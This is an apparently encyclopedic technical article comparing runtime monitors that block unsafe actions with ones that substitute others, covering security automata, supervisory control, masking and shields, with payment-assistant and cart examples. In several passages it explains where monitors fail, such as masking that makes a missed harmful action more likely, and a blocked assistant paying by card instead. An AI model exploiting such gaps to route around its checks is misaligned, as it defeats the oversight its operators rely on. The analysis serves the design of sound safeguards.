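# Blocking versus substituting unsafe actions in runtime monitors and shields

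## What is the difference between blocking an unsafe action and substituting another?

A runtime monitor is a component that checks each action of a controller, program or AI agent against a rule before the action takes effect, and that may intervene. Examples include firewalls, automatic emergency brakes and the approval gates around an AI agent's tool calls. Engineers use monitors mainly when they cannot verify the agent itself, for instance because it is a neural network or a human pilot. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on monitors for aircraft, spacecraft and vehicles, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that the safety proof concerns the monitor, so engineers need not repeat it whenever the controller changes. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the controller.

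A monitor can return one of three verdicts on a proposed action: allow, block, or substitute. If it allows the action, the action takes effect unchanged. If it blocks the action, it rejects it and puts nothing in its place. If it substitutes, it rejects the action and carries out a different one that it selects.

### Two examples

An AI assistant might pay a company's invoices through a bank's payment interface, under a rule that no transfer may exceed 1,000 dollars. If the assistant proposes a transfer of 5,000 dollars, a blocking monitor does not send the call. The balance stays the same, the supplier isn't paid, and staff can review the invoice later. The unsent call is a no-op, an action that has no effect. A substituting monitor must send a different call instead. It might pay 1,000 dollars on account, split the sum into five transfers, or move the money to a holding account in steps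 of 1,000 dollars. All three options obey the rule as written, and the rule does not determine which one to choose.

In the second example, a cart rolls towards a wall on a track with negligible resistance. The cart is 8 metres from the wall and moves at 3 metres per second, and its motor can change its speed by at most 1 metre per second each second. The rule forbids acceleration towards the wall within 10 metres of it. The controller proposes to accelerate. If the monitor blocks this action, the motor receives no command and the cart keeps rolling at 3 metres per second. Hobbs and colleagues use the same model for a car approaching a wall, and in their equations zero input also means constant velocity. The table shows what happens if the controller keeps proposing full acceleration and the monitor returns the same verdict every time.

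| Verdict | Acceleration applied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | +1 m/s² | The cart hits the wall after 2 seconds, at 5 m/s |
| Block | 0 | The cart hits the wall after about 2.7 seconds, at 3 m/s |
| Substitute full braking | −1 m/s² | The cart stops after 3 seconds, 3.5 metres short of the wall |

Blocking made the collision later and slower but did not prevent it, even though the cart obeyed the rule against accelerating within the 10 metres. Blocking would have sufficed if there had been enough friction for the cart to coast to rest in time. Unlike the payment interface, which waits for the next call, a physical system keeps changing after an action is blocked. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning-based robotics, lists as one of the field's basic difficulties that the robot's body and surroundings go on changing while the robot senses and computes.

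### Traces, safety properties and recoverable states

The trace of a run is the sequence of actions that take effect. It includes actions the monitor substitutes but not proposals it rejects. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) models a monitor as a machine that turns one sequence of actions into another. The outside world observes only the output sequence.

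Rules apply to traces because a single action is often harmless by itself. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a program that may read files and send messages, but may not send a message after it has read a file. To enforce this rule, the monitor has to record whether the program has read a file, because that determines whether a message is allowed.

A safety property is a requirement of the form "this never happens". More exactly, it is a requirement whose every violation an observer can recognise after finitely many steps, so that no continuation of the run can repair it. Write P(σ) for "trace σ obeys the rule". Then P is a safety property if, for every trace σ,

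¬P(σ) ⇒ there is a finite beginning σ′ of σ such that ¬P(τ) for every trace τ that begins with σ′.

The transfer limit is a safety property because a transfer of 5,000 dollars remains a breach whatever the assistant does afterwards. "Every invoice is eventually paid" is not a safety property, because the payment may always come later. In Schneider's example, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver the service. It cannot make the seller deliver, and a seller who stops without delivering has broken no safety property.

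In physical systems the rule usually concerns the state of the system, such as the position of the cart, and the present state can satisfy the rule when a violation is already certain. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not crashed, and no driver could prevent the crash. Designers therefore need the recoverable set: the states from which some available sequence of actions keeps the system safe from then on. Control theorists call the largest such set the viability kernel. For the cart it follows from the stopping distance. At speed v, with braking of at most b, the cart needs v²/2b to stop, so at distance d from the wall it is recoverable exactly when

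v² ≤ 2bd.

With v = 3, b = 1 and d = 8, this becomes 9 ≤ 16, so the cart can still stop. Under full acceleration it leaves the recoverable set after about half a second. If the monitor blocks the acceleration, the cart leaves the set after about 1.2 seconds, at 4.5 metres from the wall, and after that even full braking can't stop it before the wall. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) makes the point with a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, when no instrument would register anything abnormal.

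The inequality depends on a braking rate that somebody had to supply. If the wheels slip and the cart brakes at only half that rate, it needs 9 metres to stop. At 8 metres it can no longer stop in time, even though the monitor calculates that there is room to spare. The term "specification" therefore covers everything the designers must state for the monitor to work: the rule, the model of the world, the sensors they trust and, for a substituting monitor, how it chooses the replacement.

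A false alarm occurs when a monitor rejects an acceptable action, and a miss occurs when it lets a harmful one through. How many of each a designer can tolerate depends on the application. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors with collision avoidance in fighter aircraft. Lift designers must keep misses very rare, because a miss means the doors close on a person, but they can tolerate false alarms because the passenger can nearly always take the stairs. Designers of the aircraft system accept very few false alarms, because an unnecessary manoeuvre interrupts the mission.

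The other pair of criteria, soundness and transparency, comes from computer security. A monitor is sound if its output always obeys the rule, and transparent if it leaves unchanged every run that already obeys the rule. Ligatti and colleagues require both, but they let a transparent monitor alter such a run if the change preserves its meaning. Transparency rules out a useless monitor that enforces the 1,000-dollar limit by blocking every transfer. However, a monitor can meet both criteria even if the rule itself is inadequate. The monitor that let the cart roll into the wall, for example, was sound and transparent with respect to a rule about acceleration.

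### Where the two families come from

Monitors that block actions originated in computer security and in the control of factories and similar installations. Schneider studied mechanisms, including firewalls and operating system kernels, that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. He showed that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties. Termination is the most severe form of blocking because it also prevents everything that would have followed. Ramadge and Wonham founded supervisory control, a field of engineering, in the early 1980s. Their paper *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) describes the field's subject as systems that move by abrupt events, such as a machine breakdown or the arrival of a data packet. A supervisor in their sense can disable some of these events but cannot make any of them occur. This is close to what computer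 scientists call masking, which removes forbidden actions from the agent's options before it chooses. Wonham, Cai and Rudie, in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (2018), recall that the field adopted "supervisor" for a disabling agent to distinguish it from a controller, conventionally a "forcing agent".

Monitors that substitute come mostly from aerospace and robotics, where stopping is often impossible because, for example, a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. The oldest of the three main designs is the Simplex architecture. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, describe it as a trusted component that takes control when an untrusted one violates a safety property. The untrusted component is the nominal controller, whose commands the monitor checks, and the trusted one is the fallback controller, which is simple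 enough for engineers to verify. Control barrier function filters, which came later from control theory, change the proposed command only as much as a safety constraint requires, without a handover. Shields come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. Alshiekh and colleagues applied earlier work on shields by Bloem and others to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. Their post-posed shield sits behind the agent and replaces its unsafe actions. They also describe a version that sits in front of the agent and gives it a list of safe actions, which is masking.

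The families have since borrowed from each other. Ligatti and colleagues studied security monitors that can suppress a program's actions and also insert actions on its behalf. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) lets the supervisor force certain events, and *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) covers such supervisors when they see only some of the events. A monitor's field of origin therefore no longer reliably indicates what it does with a rejected action.

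### What the designers have to state

In a footnote, Schneider called the substitution of an acceptable step for an unacceptable one "not materially different" from termination. He was asking which rules a monitor can enforce, and he argued that a monitor that can either halt the program or notify it so that it can try another step can enforce exactly the same rules as one that can only halt it. Ligatti and colleagues later showed that a monitor free to insert and suppress actions can enforce some rules that are not safety properties, so the equivalence has limits. Both results assume that the rule matches what its designers intended. When the specification is wrong, blocking and substitution differ for another reason, related to how much the designers had to specify.

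A blocking monitor needs a statement of what is bad, and a substituting monitor also needs a statement of what to do instead. In *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, Cassar (2018) criticizes most approaches for making specification writers work out how to enforce a property as well as which property they want. He proposes deriving the monitor automatically from a logical formula, but his procedure covers only formulas that a monitor can enforce by suppression alone, where there is no replacement to choose. Replacements can also be chosen automatically, as when a barrier function filter computes the nearest permitted command, but someone still has to decide that the nearest permitted command is the right one to send.

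This second statement can be wrong even when everything else is right. If the 5,000-dollar invoice is a forgery, the limit is still sensible and the monitor still detects the breach correctly. The company loses nothing if the monitor blocks the payment, but it loses 1,000 dollars, with no rule broken, if the monitor pays that amount on account. Similarly, if a second cart follows closely behind the first, the rule about the wall and the stopping distance are still correct, but full braking now causes a collision from behind that the designers never considered.

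Errors in the parts of the specification that both kinds of monitor share also have different effects, depending on whether the monitor blocks or substitutes. If the payment monitor misreads an amount and blocks a legitimate transfer, the supplier waits for the money. If a braking monitor mistakes a shadow for a wall, the vehicle brakes hard on an open road, an action that nobody proposed. Hobbs and colleagues mention a severe version of this risk in Auto GCAS, the system that pulls F-16 fighters out of dives towards the ground. Its designers had to make sure that a failed navigation unit could not cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the terrain.

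Blocking is still not better in general, because stating what to do instead is also what saved the cart. A monitor also can't always choose between blocking and substituting. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) sorts actions by the power a monitor has over them: it can both insert and block some actions, only insert others, only block others, and only observe the rest. A monitor with no access to the cart's brakes can block the command to accelerate, but it can only observe motion already under way.

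## What does pure removal still guarantee when the rule is wrong?

A monitor that can only remove actions cannot make a system do anything it could not already do, even when the monitor's rule is wrong. This is the main formal argument for blocking. It applies almost without exception to monitors that halt a program or disable events, but only partly to monitors that mask actions, or that drop one action and let the run continue.

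### The containment argument

Let L be the set of traces a system can produce without a monitor, including traces of unfinished runs. Let M be the set of traces it can produce with the monitor.

1. The monitor only removes. Every action that takes effect is one that the system chose itself, at a point it could also have reached without the monitor.
2. Every trace in M is therefore also in L, or M ⊆ L.
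3. If x occurs in no trace in L, then x occurs in no trace in M.

Here x can be a single action, such as closing the company's bank account, or a pattern, such as paying the same invoice twice.

The argument depends on what the monitor can do, not on how it decides. It therefore holds when the rule is too strict, too lax or meaningless, and when sensors are broken. It holds even when an attacker controls the monitor, as long as the monitor can only remove actions.

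Suppose a monitor halts the payment assistant at the first transfer above the limit, and someone has mistyped the limit. If the limit is 10 dollars instead of 1,000, the monitor halts the assistant almost at once, and the company loses the use of it. If the limit is 100,000 dollars, the 5,000-dollar transfer goes through, as it would have without a monitor. Where the argument holds, a wrong rule has only these two bad effects: false alarms make the system less useful, and misses leave the danger as it was.

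Schneider draws a similar conclusion from his model of halting monitors. Ruling out more runs never breaks a rule that such a monitor can enforce, so a monitor with an overly strict rule also enforces every weaker rule that the strict one implies. He adds that the strict rule may forbid acceptable runs, or even all of them. Several halting monitors running side by side enforce all their rules together. A mistake in one rule can cause unnecessary halts, but it cannot undo the protection that the other monitors provide.

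The comparison is always with the same system in the same position. If the company gives the assistant access to larger accounts because it trusts the monitor, L grows, and a miss can cost more than before.

### Halting and security automata

Schneider describes halting monitors with a device that he calls a security automaton. It has a set of states, one or more initial states, a set of input symbols that stand for the program's possible steps, and a transition function δ. For each state q and step s, δ(q, s) is the set of states that may come next. The monitor keeps a set Q′ of current states, and before each step s it computes

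new Q′ = the union of δ(q, s) over all q in Q′.

The step takes effect if the new set contains at least one state. Otherwise, the automaton has no transition for that step, and the monitor terminates the program before the step happens.

The rule against sending a message after reading a file needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". In "no file read", reading a file leads to "file read" and every other step leaves the state unchanged. In "file read", sending has no transition and every other step leaves the state unchanged. If a program attempts "send, read, calculate, send", the first three steps take effect and the monitor halts the program before the second send. The output is a prefix (an unaltered beginning) of the run. Ligatti and colleagues call monitors of this kind truncation automata.

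The same example shows how a monitor can miss violations. Schneider points out that the automaton captures the informal rule only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending a message, and that some of these may be hidden deep inside the program. If the designers overlook one, the program can use it to send a message after reading a file, just as it could without the monitor.

Schneider's proof that halting enforces only safety properties rests on three limits:

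- The monitor watches a single run, so the rule must be one that each run obeys or breaks by itself.
- The monitor cannot see the future. It must halt a run whose beginning breaks the rule, even if a later step would have put matters right, because the program might stop before that step.
- The monitor can reject a run only after finitely many steps.

Together these conditions amount to the definition of a safety property.

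Conversely, Ligatti and colleagues proved that program monitors can enforce every computable safety property except the one that counts every run as a violation. The empty run satisfies every other safety property, so a halting monitor always has an acceptable point at which to stop.

"Computable" means that the monitor can decide whether any finite beginning of a run breaks the rule. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), credit this condition to Viswanathan and illustrate it with a rule that protects the boot sector of a disk. No general procedure can determine in advance whether an arbitrary program will ever write to the boot sector, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem. A monitor only has to check each write when the program attempts it, and each check takes a finite time.

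Hamlen and his co-authors also corrected the earlier theory by showing that computable safety properties are only an upper bound on what a monitor can enforce, because the monitor's own intervention may break the rule. For example, a monitor that can only terminate programs cannot enforce the rule "no program may terminate". This is consistent with the result of Ligatti and colleagues because the two models treat termination differently. Hamlen and colleagues record termination as an event in the trace, which makes the rule a safety property. Ligatti and colleagues let a finite run end without such an event, and they classify nontermination as a liveness property, meaning that every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it.

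Termination is also an exception to containment. A halting monitor can stop a program that would never stop by itself, which introduces a new behavior. This is harmless for an invoice program, but for a program that regulates an engine, it may be the event that the designers fear most. Step 1 of the argument therefore holds only if stopping does not count as an action with consequences.

Hamlen and colleagues describe another way removal can fail, which is by coming too late. A service lends a resource to one program at a time. A program signals that it has finished with the resource, the service lends it to a second program, and then the first program uses it again. A monitor that waits for this later use detects the breach correctly, but by then the second program has the resource and the service cannot take it back from either program. To prevent the breach, the monitor would have had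 to remove the first program's signal, which requires determining whether that program will use the resource again. No monitor can determine this for every program.

### Disabling events in a plant

Supervisory control starts from a system, called the plant, in which more than one event can usually happen next. Ramadge and Wonham represent the plant as a language, a set of event sequences that includes every prefix of each sequence in it. One of their examples is a machine that can be idle, working or down. "Start" takes it from idle to working, "finish" takes it from working to idle, "break down" takes it from working to down, and "repair" takes it from down to idle.

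A supervisor can disable only the controllable events. In the standard definition, as Schmidt, Marchand and Gaudin (2006) give it, a supervisor S assigns to each sequence s that has occurred so far a set S(s) of enabled events, and this set must include every uncontrollable event. The supervised language then grows step by step from the empty sequence. A sequence s followed by an event σ belongs to it exactly when

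- s already belongs to it,
- σ is in S(s), and
- the plant itself can produce s followed by σ.

The last condition applies at every step, so it guarantees that the supervised language is a subset of the plant's language for every possible S, even an absurd one. Reniers and Cai keep this condition in their definition, even though their supervisors can also force events.

Uncontrollable events limit which rules a supervisor can enforce. Suppose it can disable "start" and "repair", but not "finish" or "break down". The engineers want the machine to work and never break down. The supervisor cannot achieve this, because "start" may be followed by a breakdown that it cannot prevent. It can rule out breakdowns only by disabling "start", and then the machine does no work. Control theorists call a desired set of sequences controllable if no uncontrollable event can lead out of it. More exactly, whenever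 s is the beginning of a desired sequence and the plant can produce an uncontrollable event u after s, then s followed by u must also be the beginning of a desired sequence.

That outcome satisfies containment, and so does a machine that gets stuck halfway through a job. Ramadge and Wonham therefore mark some sequences as completed tasks, which in the example are the sequences that end with the machine idle. A system is nonblocking if each sequence it can produce is the beginning of some completed task. ("Blocking" here does not mean rejecting an action.) The machine by itself is nonblocking, since it can always finish its job or undergo repair. If a faulty rule disables "repair", the machine can still start and break down, but it can never recover. Containment still holds, because the plant could also have produced every sequence that the supervised machine produces, but the supervised machine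 is no longer nonblocking, because it cannot complete a task after a breakdown.

Designers check the nonblocking requirement on a model of the plant, so the check is only as reliable as the model. If the model includes an automatic restart that the real machine lacks, a supervisor that disables "repair" passes the check but leaves the machine down.

### Suppressing one action while the run continues

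A monitor can also drop a single action and let the program continue. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* distinguishes this power from the power to abort. The output is then a subsequence of the run, with some actions missing and the rest in their original order. Every prefix is a subsequence, but a subsequence can also have gaps in the middle, which can make it a trace the program could never have produced by itself.

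Suppose a shopping program takes an item from the shelf, either pays for it or puts it back, and then leaves the shop. Its complete runs are "take, pay, leave" and "take, put back, leave". A faulty rule forbids "pay".

| Kind of removal | Actions that take effect | Could the program have done this without the monitor? |
|---|---|---|
| Halting | take | Yes, both runs begin this way |
| Disabling | take, put back, leave | Yes |
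| Masking | take, put back, leave | Yes |
| Suppressing | take, leave | No |

Suppressing "pay" has turned a purchase into a theft. The program proposed every action in the trace, but on its own it never leaves the shop with an item it has not paid for. When a monitor silently suppresses "pay", the program moves on as if the payment had gone through. If a supervisor disables "pay" instead, the program stays at the point where it must pay or put the item back before it can leave.

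A false alarm can therefore cause harm as well as reduce usefulness. If a program copies a file and then deletes the original, and the monitor mistakenly suppresses only the copy, the program deletes the only version.

Suppression preserves requirements that a trace still meets no matter which of its actions are deleted, such as "never close the account", "at most three transfers a day" and "no message after a file read". It can break requirements in which one action makes a later one acceptable, such as "leave only after paying" or "delete only after copying". Before relying on suppression, designers can check whether any later action depends on one they might drop.

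The distinction matters for software agents because a monitor that drops one call while the agent carries on is a suppressing monitor. If the monitor reports that a payment failed, and the program already has a procedure for failed payments, the run is again one that could have happened without the monitor, since payments sometimes fail anyway. Silence or a false report of success does not guarantee this. In some cases the monitor cannot even pretend that the action succeeded. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* repeats an example from Ligatti and colleagues in which a program sends an email and then acts on the reply, which comes only if the email is really sent.

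### Masking and the probability of a miss

Masking removes forbidden actions from the list before the agent chooses. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey and benchmark of methods with hard safety guarantees, give the formula for an agent that chooses at random among a finite number of actions. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s, and let φ(s, a) be 1 if the safety check passes the action and 0 if it does not. The masked probability is

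πₘ(a|s) = φ(s, a) · π(a|s) / Σ π(a′|s),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ that pass the check. The division is called renormalisation, and it makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again.

Because π(a|s) is a factor in the formula's numerator, an action that had probability zero before masking still has probability zero afterwards. Since this holds at every step, the masked agent can only produce traces that were already possible. However, masking can change the probabilities of those traces for the worse.

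Suppose that an assistant has to free some disk space and has three options. It deletes the temporary files with probability 0.90, asks the user with probability 0.09 and deletes the backups with probability 0.01. Deleting the backups is harmful, but the rule misses it. The rule flags the deletion of the temporary files. After masking, the two remaining probabilities add up to 0.10, so the new values are

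- ask the user: 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.90
- delete the backups: 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.10

If the mask removes actions with a total probability of r, it multiplies the probability of every remaining action by 1/(1 − r). When r is 0.9, a harmful action that the mask fails to remove becomes ten times as likely. The effect is largest when the agent strongly prefers the actions the mask removes.

Whether masking still helps depends on whether the flagged action was harmful. The table gives the probability of harm in a single step. For comparison, it includes a monitor that lets the assistant choose freely and then blocks the flagged action, so nothing happens in that step.

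| | Deleting the temporary files is harmless (false alarm) | Deleting the temporary files is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| Block after the choice | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mask before the choice | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Masking reduces the risk from 0.91 to 0.10 when the flag is correct, but raises it from 0.01 to 0.10 when the flag is a false alarm. A stricter rule that also flags the question to the user leaves deleting the backups as the only option, so its probability rises to 1. Blocking after the choice keeps the risk at 0.01 in either case, but only if the assistant does not try again. If it draws again, with the same probabilities, until some action passes, the probability that it deletes the backups is 0.01 + 0.9 · 0.01 + 0.9² · 0.01 + …, which adds up to 0.10, so repeated blocking has the same effect as masking.

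Krasowski and colleagues exclude this problem by assuming that their safety check may reject safe actions but never passes an unsafe one. They also require a model that covers all the safety-relevant behaviour of the system and its surroundings. Under these assumptions, every action left after masking is safe, so it doesn't matter how the probabilities shift among them. The disk example differs only in that its check misses an unsafe action.

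Containment also fails for masked agents that do not choose at random. Many trained agents score each action and take the highest-scoring one. In Q-learning, a common method of this kind, the masked agent takes the highest-scoring action that remains, as Krasowski and colleagues describe. If the mask removes the top-scoring action and deleting the backups scores second, the agent deletes the backups, which it would never do without the mask. This produces a new trace even though the monitor only removed an option. Containment holds for masking only if L includes everything the agent might choose, not just what it would choose without the mask.

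### Requirements outside the argument

Even when M is a subset of L, the monitored system can violate requirements that the original system met. Some of these requirements concern the set of runs as a whole. Schneider's example is information flow, which is what an observer can infer about a secret. Suppose a program holds a secret bit and publishes a bit chosen at random. The published bit reveals nothing about the secret, because all four combinations can occur. Now suppose a faulty monitor halts the program whenever the published bit would differ from the secret one. Each remaining run was possible before, but anyone who sees a published bit now knows the secret.

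A false alarm can also violate requirements that something must eventually happen. Suppose a program locks a file, writes to it and unlocks it again. If a monitor wrongly halts the program at the write, the file stays locked and other programs wait for it indefinitely. The resulting trace, "lock", is how a normal run begins, and the harm comes from the steps that never follow. Similarly, when the company loses its payment assistant, its suppliers never receive their money.

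Schneider considers a deadline rule under which nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, because an observer can recognise a breach as soon as the time is up. Halting cannot enforce it, because a monitor can stop a program but not the clock, and halting a program that holds the resource may even cause the breach. The blocked cart in the earlier example hit the wall because its position, like the clock, kept changing. If the rule counts the program's execution steps instead of seconds, halting does enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps.

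Finally, the argument assumes that the agent does not react to a refusal. An assistant that learns its bank transfer was blocked might pay the supplier by credit card instead. The assistant chose every action in that run, but it would never have paid by card if the transfer had gone through. Halting avoids the problem because the agent takes no further action. A monitor that refuses one action and lets the agent continue can rely on containment only if L already includes whatever the agent does after a refusal.

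## When does refusing an action amount to choosing another?

Blocking leaves a system alone only if the system has a no-op, and many systems do not have one. The motors of a moving machine, for example, receive a command at every tick of its control clock. If a monitor rejects a command, somebody has to specify whether the motors receive zero thrust, the previous command, or a command to brake instead. The main argument for substitution is that when no neutral option exists, a monitor that refuses one action also selects another, so its designers might as well choose a good one.

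### What "no action" does

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) studies monitors for AI agents that call software tools. Ray bases blocking on the no-op, defined as an action with no external effect. Ray judges a trace safe or unsafe only by its external effects, so adding a no-op can never turn an acceptable trace into a violation. Blocking is therefore a safe default for every safety property that at least one run satisfies. Ray notes that this definition leaves out the delay a block causes, whether the agent notices it, and any retries that follow.

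The definition can mislead even in software. Suppose the payment assistant tries to cancel a standing order an hour before the bank is due to pay it, and the monitor wrongly blocks the call. The assistant's trace is empty and breaks no rule, but the money still leaves the account because the bank pays on schedule without waiting for the assistant's next call.

In a moving machine, refusing an action amounts to choosing another at every tick. Suppose the cart is 1 metre from the wall and moving towards it at 2 metres per second, and its motor can now change its speed by up to 2 metres per second each second. The monitor rejects a command to accelerate. The table shows what happens if the motor receives the same replacement at every tick from then on.

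| What the motor receives | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Zero | The cart hits the wall after 0.5 seconds, at 2 m/s |
| The previous command, which was full acceleration | The cart hits the wall after about 0.4 seconds, at 2.8 m/s |
| The previous command, which was full braking | The cart stops at the wall after 1 second, then rolls backwards |
| Full braking until the cart stands still | The cart stops after 1 second, exactly at the wall |

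The stopping distance in the last row is v²/(2b) = 4/4 = 1 metre. "The monitor blocked the command" could describe any of the four rows.

Control engineers face the choice between the first three rows when networks lose messages. *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?* (Schenato, 2009) compares the two simplest responses to a lost command, applying zero and repeating the last command received. It works out the best constant controller setting for each and compares their performance on numerical examples. Neither response was better in general, even for systems whose state is a single number. Schenato studied accidental losses, but when a monitor has rejected a command, there is a further reason to distrust repeating the previous one, because it came from the same controller.

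Research on side effects has run into the same difficulty. An impact regularizer penalizes a learning agent for changing its surroundings, and it measures the change against a baseline, often what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that doing nothing is safe for a cleaning robot but probably causes a crash for a car on a highway. Experts can sometimes write a safe baseline policy by hand, but this takes time and is not always feasible, and the paper calls the general problem open. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) gives the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if the agent does nothing. An agent that spills coffee in the car therefore receives no penalty, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. "Follow the road" would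 be a better baseline, but such a baseline is hard to define independently of the task.

Even "stop" can refer to different actions. Universal Robots' *Glossary*, written for users of its robot arms, lists three kinds of stop and cites IEC 60204-1, an international standard for electrical equipment. In a category 0 stop, the system cuts the power immediately and each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In category 1, the arm slows down along the path under power, and the system cuts the power once the arm is still. Category 2 is also a controlled stop, but the power stays available. According to the equipment maker Schneider Electric, a machine's risk assessment and functional requirements determine which kinds of stop it must provide. An arm that leaves its path could hit something the path avoids, so even a monitor that only stops the arm depends on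 an engineering decision about how to stop it.

Krasowski and colleagues include this point in their formal definitions, noting in a footnote that researchers usually count "taking no action" as one of the available actions, most often the one that sets every command to zero. A safety check then has to verify it like any other action, and for the cart at 1 metre, taking no action fails the check.

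### Removing early instead of replacing late

A monitor that only removes actions can still save the cart if it intervenes early enough. It forbids every action that would take the cart out of the recoverable set, rather than waiting for a dangerous command and replacing it. The agent then chooses among the remaining actions.

In theory, a monitor can always allow at least one action in a recoverable state. A state is recoverable if some sequence of actions keeps the system safe from there on. After the first action, the rest of the sequence still keeps the system safe, so the new state is also recoverable and the monitor need not forbid that action. The same holds at every later step. Krasowski and colleagues prove a version of this for actions that a safety check has verified: if the system starts in a verified state, a sequence of verified actions keeps it safe until the end of the run.

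Suppose the cart moves at 2 metres per second and the agent chooses one of three actions every tenth of a second: accelerate at 2 m/s², coast, or brake at 2 m/s². At this braking rate, a state is recoverable if v² ≤ 4d. The monitor calculates the state each action would lead to a tenth of a second later and removes any action whose resulting state fails this test.

| Distance to the wall | Accelerate | Coast | Brake |
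|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 1.3 m | removed | allowed | allowed |
| 1.0 m | removed | removed | allowed |

At 1.3 metres, for example, accelerating for one tick would leave the cart 1.09 metres from the wall at 2.2 metres per second. Then v² would be 4.84, which is more than 4d (4.36), so the monitor removes the action. At 1.0 metre, the edge of the recoverable set, only braking is left. Removing all actions but one amounts to commanding that one, so the motor receives the same command as it would from a monitor that substitutes full braking.

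Further from the wall, early removal still differs from substitution. At 1.3 metres, early removal leaves the agent to choose between coasting and braking, and the agent may have information that favours one of them. A substituting monitor that rejects acceleration at the same point makes that choice itself. The agent has fewer safe actions to choose from as it nears the wall, and the two designs coincide when only one is left.

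They also make the same errors there. If a faulty sensor reports a wall exactly at the stopping distance, the mask allows only braking, and the vehicle brakes on an open road where the agent might never have braked otherwise. The containment argument doesn't rule this out, because a masked agent's possible runs must include such an emergency stop.

The guarantee that a safe action remains depends on two conditions, the first of which is a correct model. If the brakes deliver only 1 m/s² instead of 2, the mask still lets the cart roll until it is 1 metre from the wall, then allows only braking, and the cart hits the wall at about 1.4 metres per second. The model that Krasowski and colleagues require therefore has to allow for random disturbances and anything the designers don't know exactly. A designer who isn't sure of the brakes would have to assume the weaker rate. The mask then allows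 only full braking from 2 metres, and if the brakes turn out to be good, the cart stops a metre earlier than it needed to.

Other people and vehicles make the condition harder to meet, because nothing a car does can guarantee that another driver won't hit it. According to Krasowski and colleagues, designers often respond by weakening the requirement, so that unavoidable violations caused by others do not count as unsafe. The car then always has a safe action available, in the sense that it can always avoid being at fault.

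The second condition is that the agent can take the remaining action, and takes it in time. A neural network that assigns every option some probability can do this, since masking raises the probability of the only remaining option to 1. But if that option is braking and the agent gives it a probability of exactly zero, the masking formula divides zero by zero and yields no action. A controller that can only accelerate or wait will wait when the mask forbids acceleration, and the cart coasts into the wall. Supervisors that only disable events have a similar limitation. Early removal works as a command only if the agent has to choose something at every tick and the monitor can remove "nothing" as an option.

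A mask that often leaves only one or two actions also makes learning difficult. Krasowski and colleagues note that the agent then cannot try different actions and find the best one.

### When no allowed action is left

The list of allowed actions can become empty if the model is wrong, if the system starts in an unrecoverable state, or if something appears that the model did not include. The designers then need a rule for choosing an action, called a default policy. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) includes a default policy in its formula for masking but leaves the designer to specify it. If the shield allows at least one action, the agent chooses by the masking formula from the previous section. Otherwise it follows the default policy, which amounts to substitution.

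A check that only labels actions "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't help choose between unsafe ones. Suppose an obstacle appears half a metre in front of the cart while it is moving at 2 metres per second. Accelerating, coasting and braking all lead to a collision, so the mask removes all three. But the cart hits the obstacle at about 2.4 metres per second if it accelerates, 2 if it coasts and about 1.4 if it brakes. Braking halves the energy of the impact compared with coasting. The default policy has to rank actions that the rule treats as equally forbidden, so its designers need to specify how bad each outcome is.

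One common default is to continue an earlier plan. Krasowski and colleagues describe monitors that use model predictive control, which computes a sequence of commands at each step and checks that it ends in a set of states where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If the monitor cannot find a new sequence, it carries out the rest of the previous one until the system reaches that set or the monitor finds a new sequence. This default is justified only by what was known when the calculation last succeeded, so if the calculation failed because an unexpected obstacle appeared, the old plan does not account for it.

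Shperberg and colleagues also show how a monitor can recognise a danger too late. In their example, an agent passes through states s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, where sₙ is unsafe. In each state, both available actions lead to the next state. The mistake was the action that led to s₁, since the agent could not avoid sₙ after that. Their shield keeps a table of state-action pairs that turned out to be catastrophic and never allows them again. If the table recorded only the last step before each accident, it would eventually forbid both actions in the state just before sₙ, and the default policy would take over when no policy could avoid sₙ.

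To avoid this, Shperberg and colleagues assume that the agent receives feedback about which action was the real mistake. They suggest that this feedback could come from a simulator that analysts run backwards from the accident, or from experts who investigate, as they do after aviation accidents. They also assume that the shield is accurate, because a shield with errors may discard good actions.

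### Forcing an event before the plant acts

The cart's controller proposed the dangerous action, but in many systems the danger comes from the plant, so the monitor has no proposal to reject. *Modular Control of Discrete Event System for Modeling and Mitigating Power System* (2025) deals with cascading failures in electricity grids, in which the loss of one transmission line can overload others. Overloading and line tripping (automatic disconnection) are uncontrollable events, meaning that a supervisor cannot disable them. A supervisor can, however, order load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers. The paper models load shedding as a forcible event, which the supervisor can trigger to pre-empt whatever the plant would otherwise have done next.

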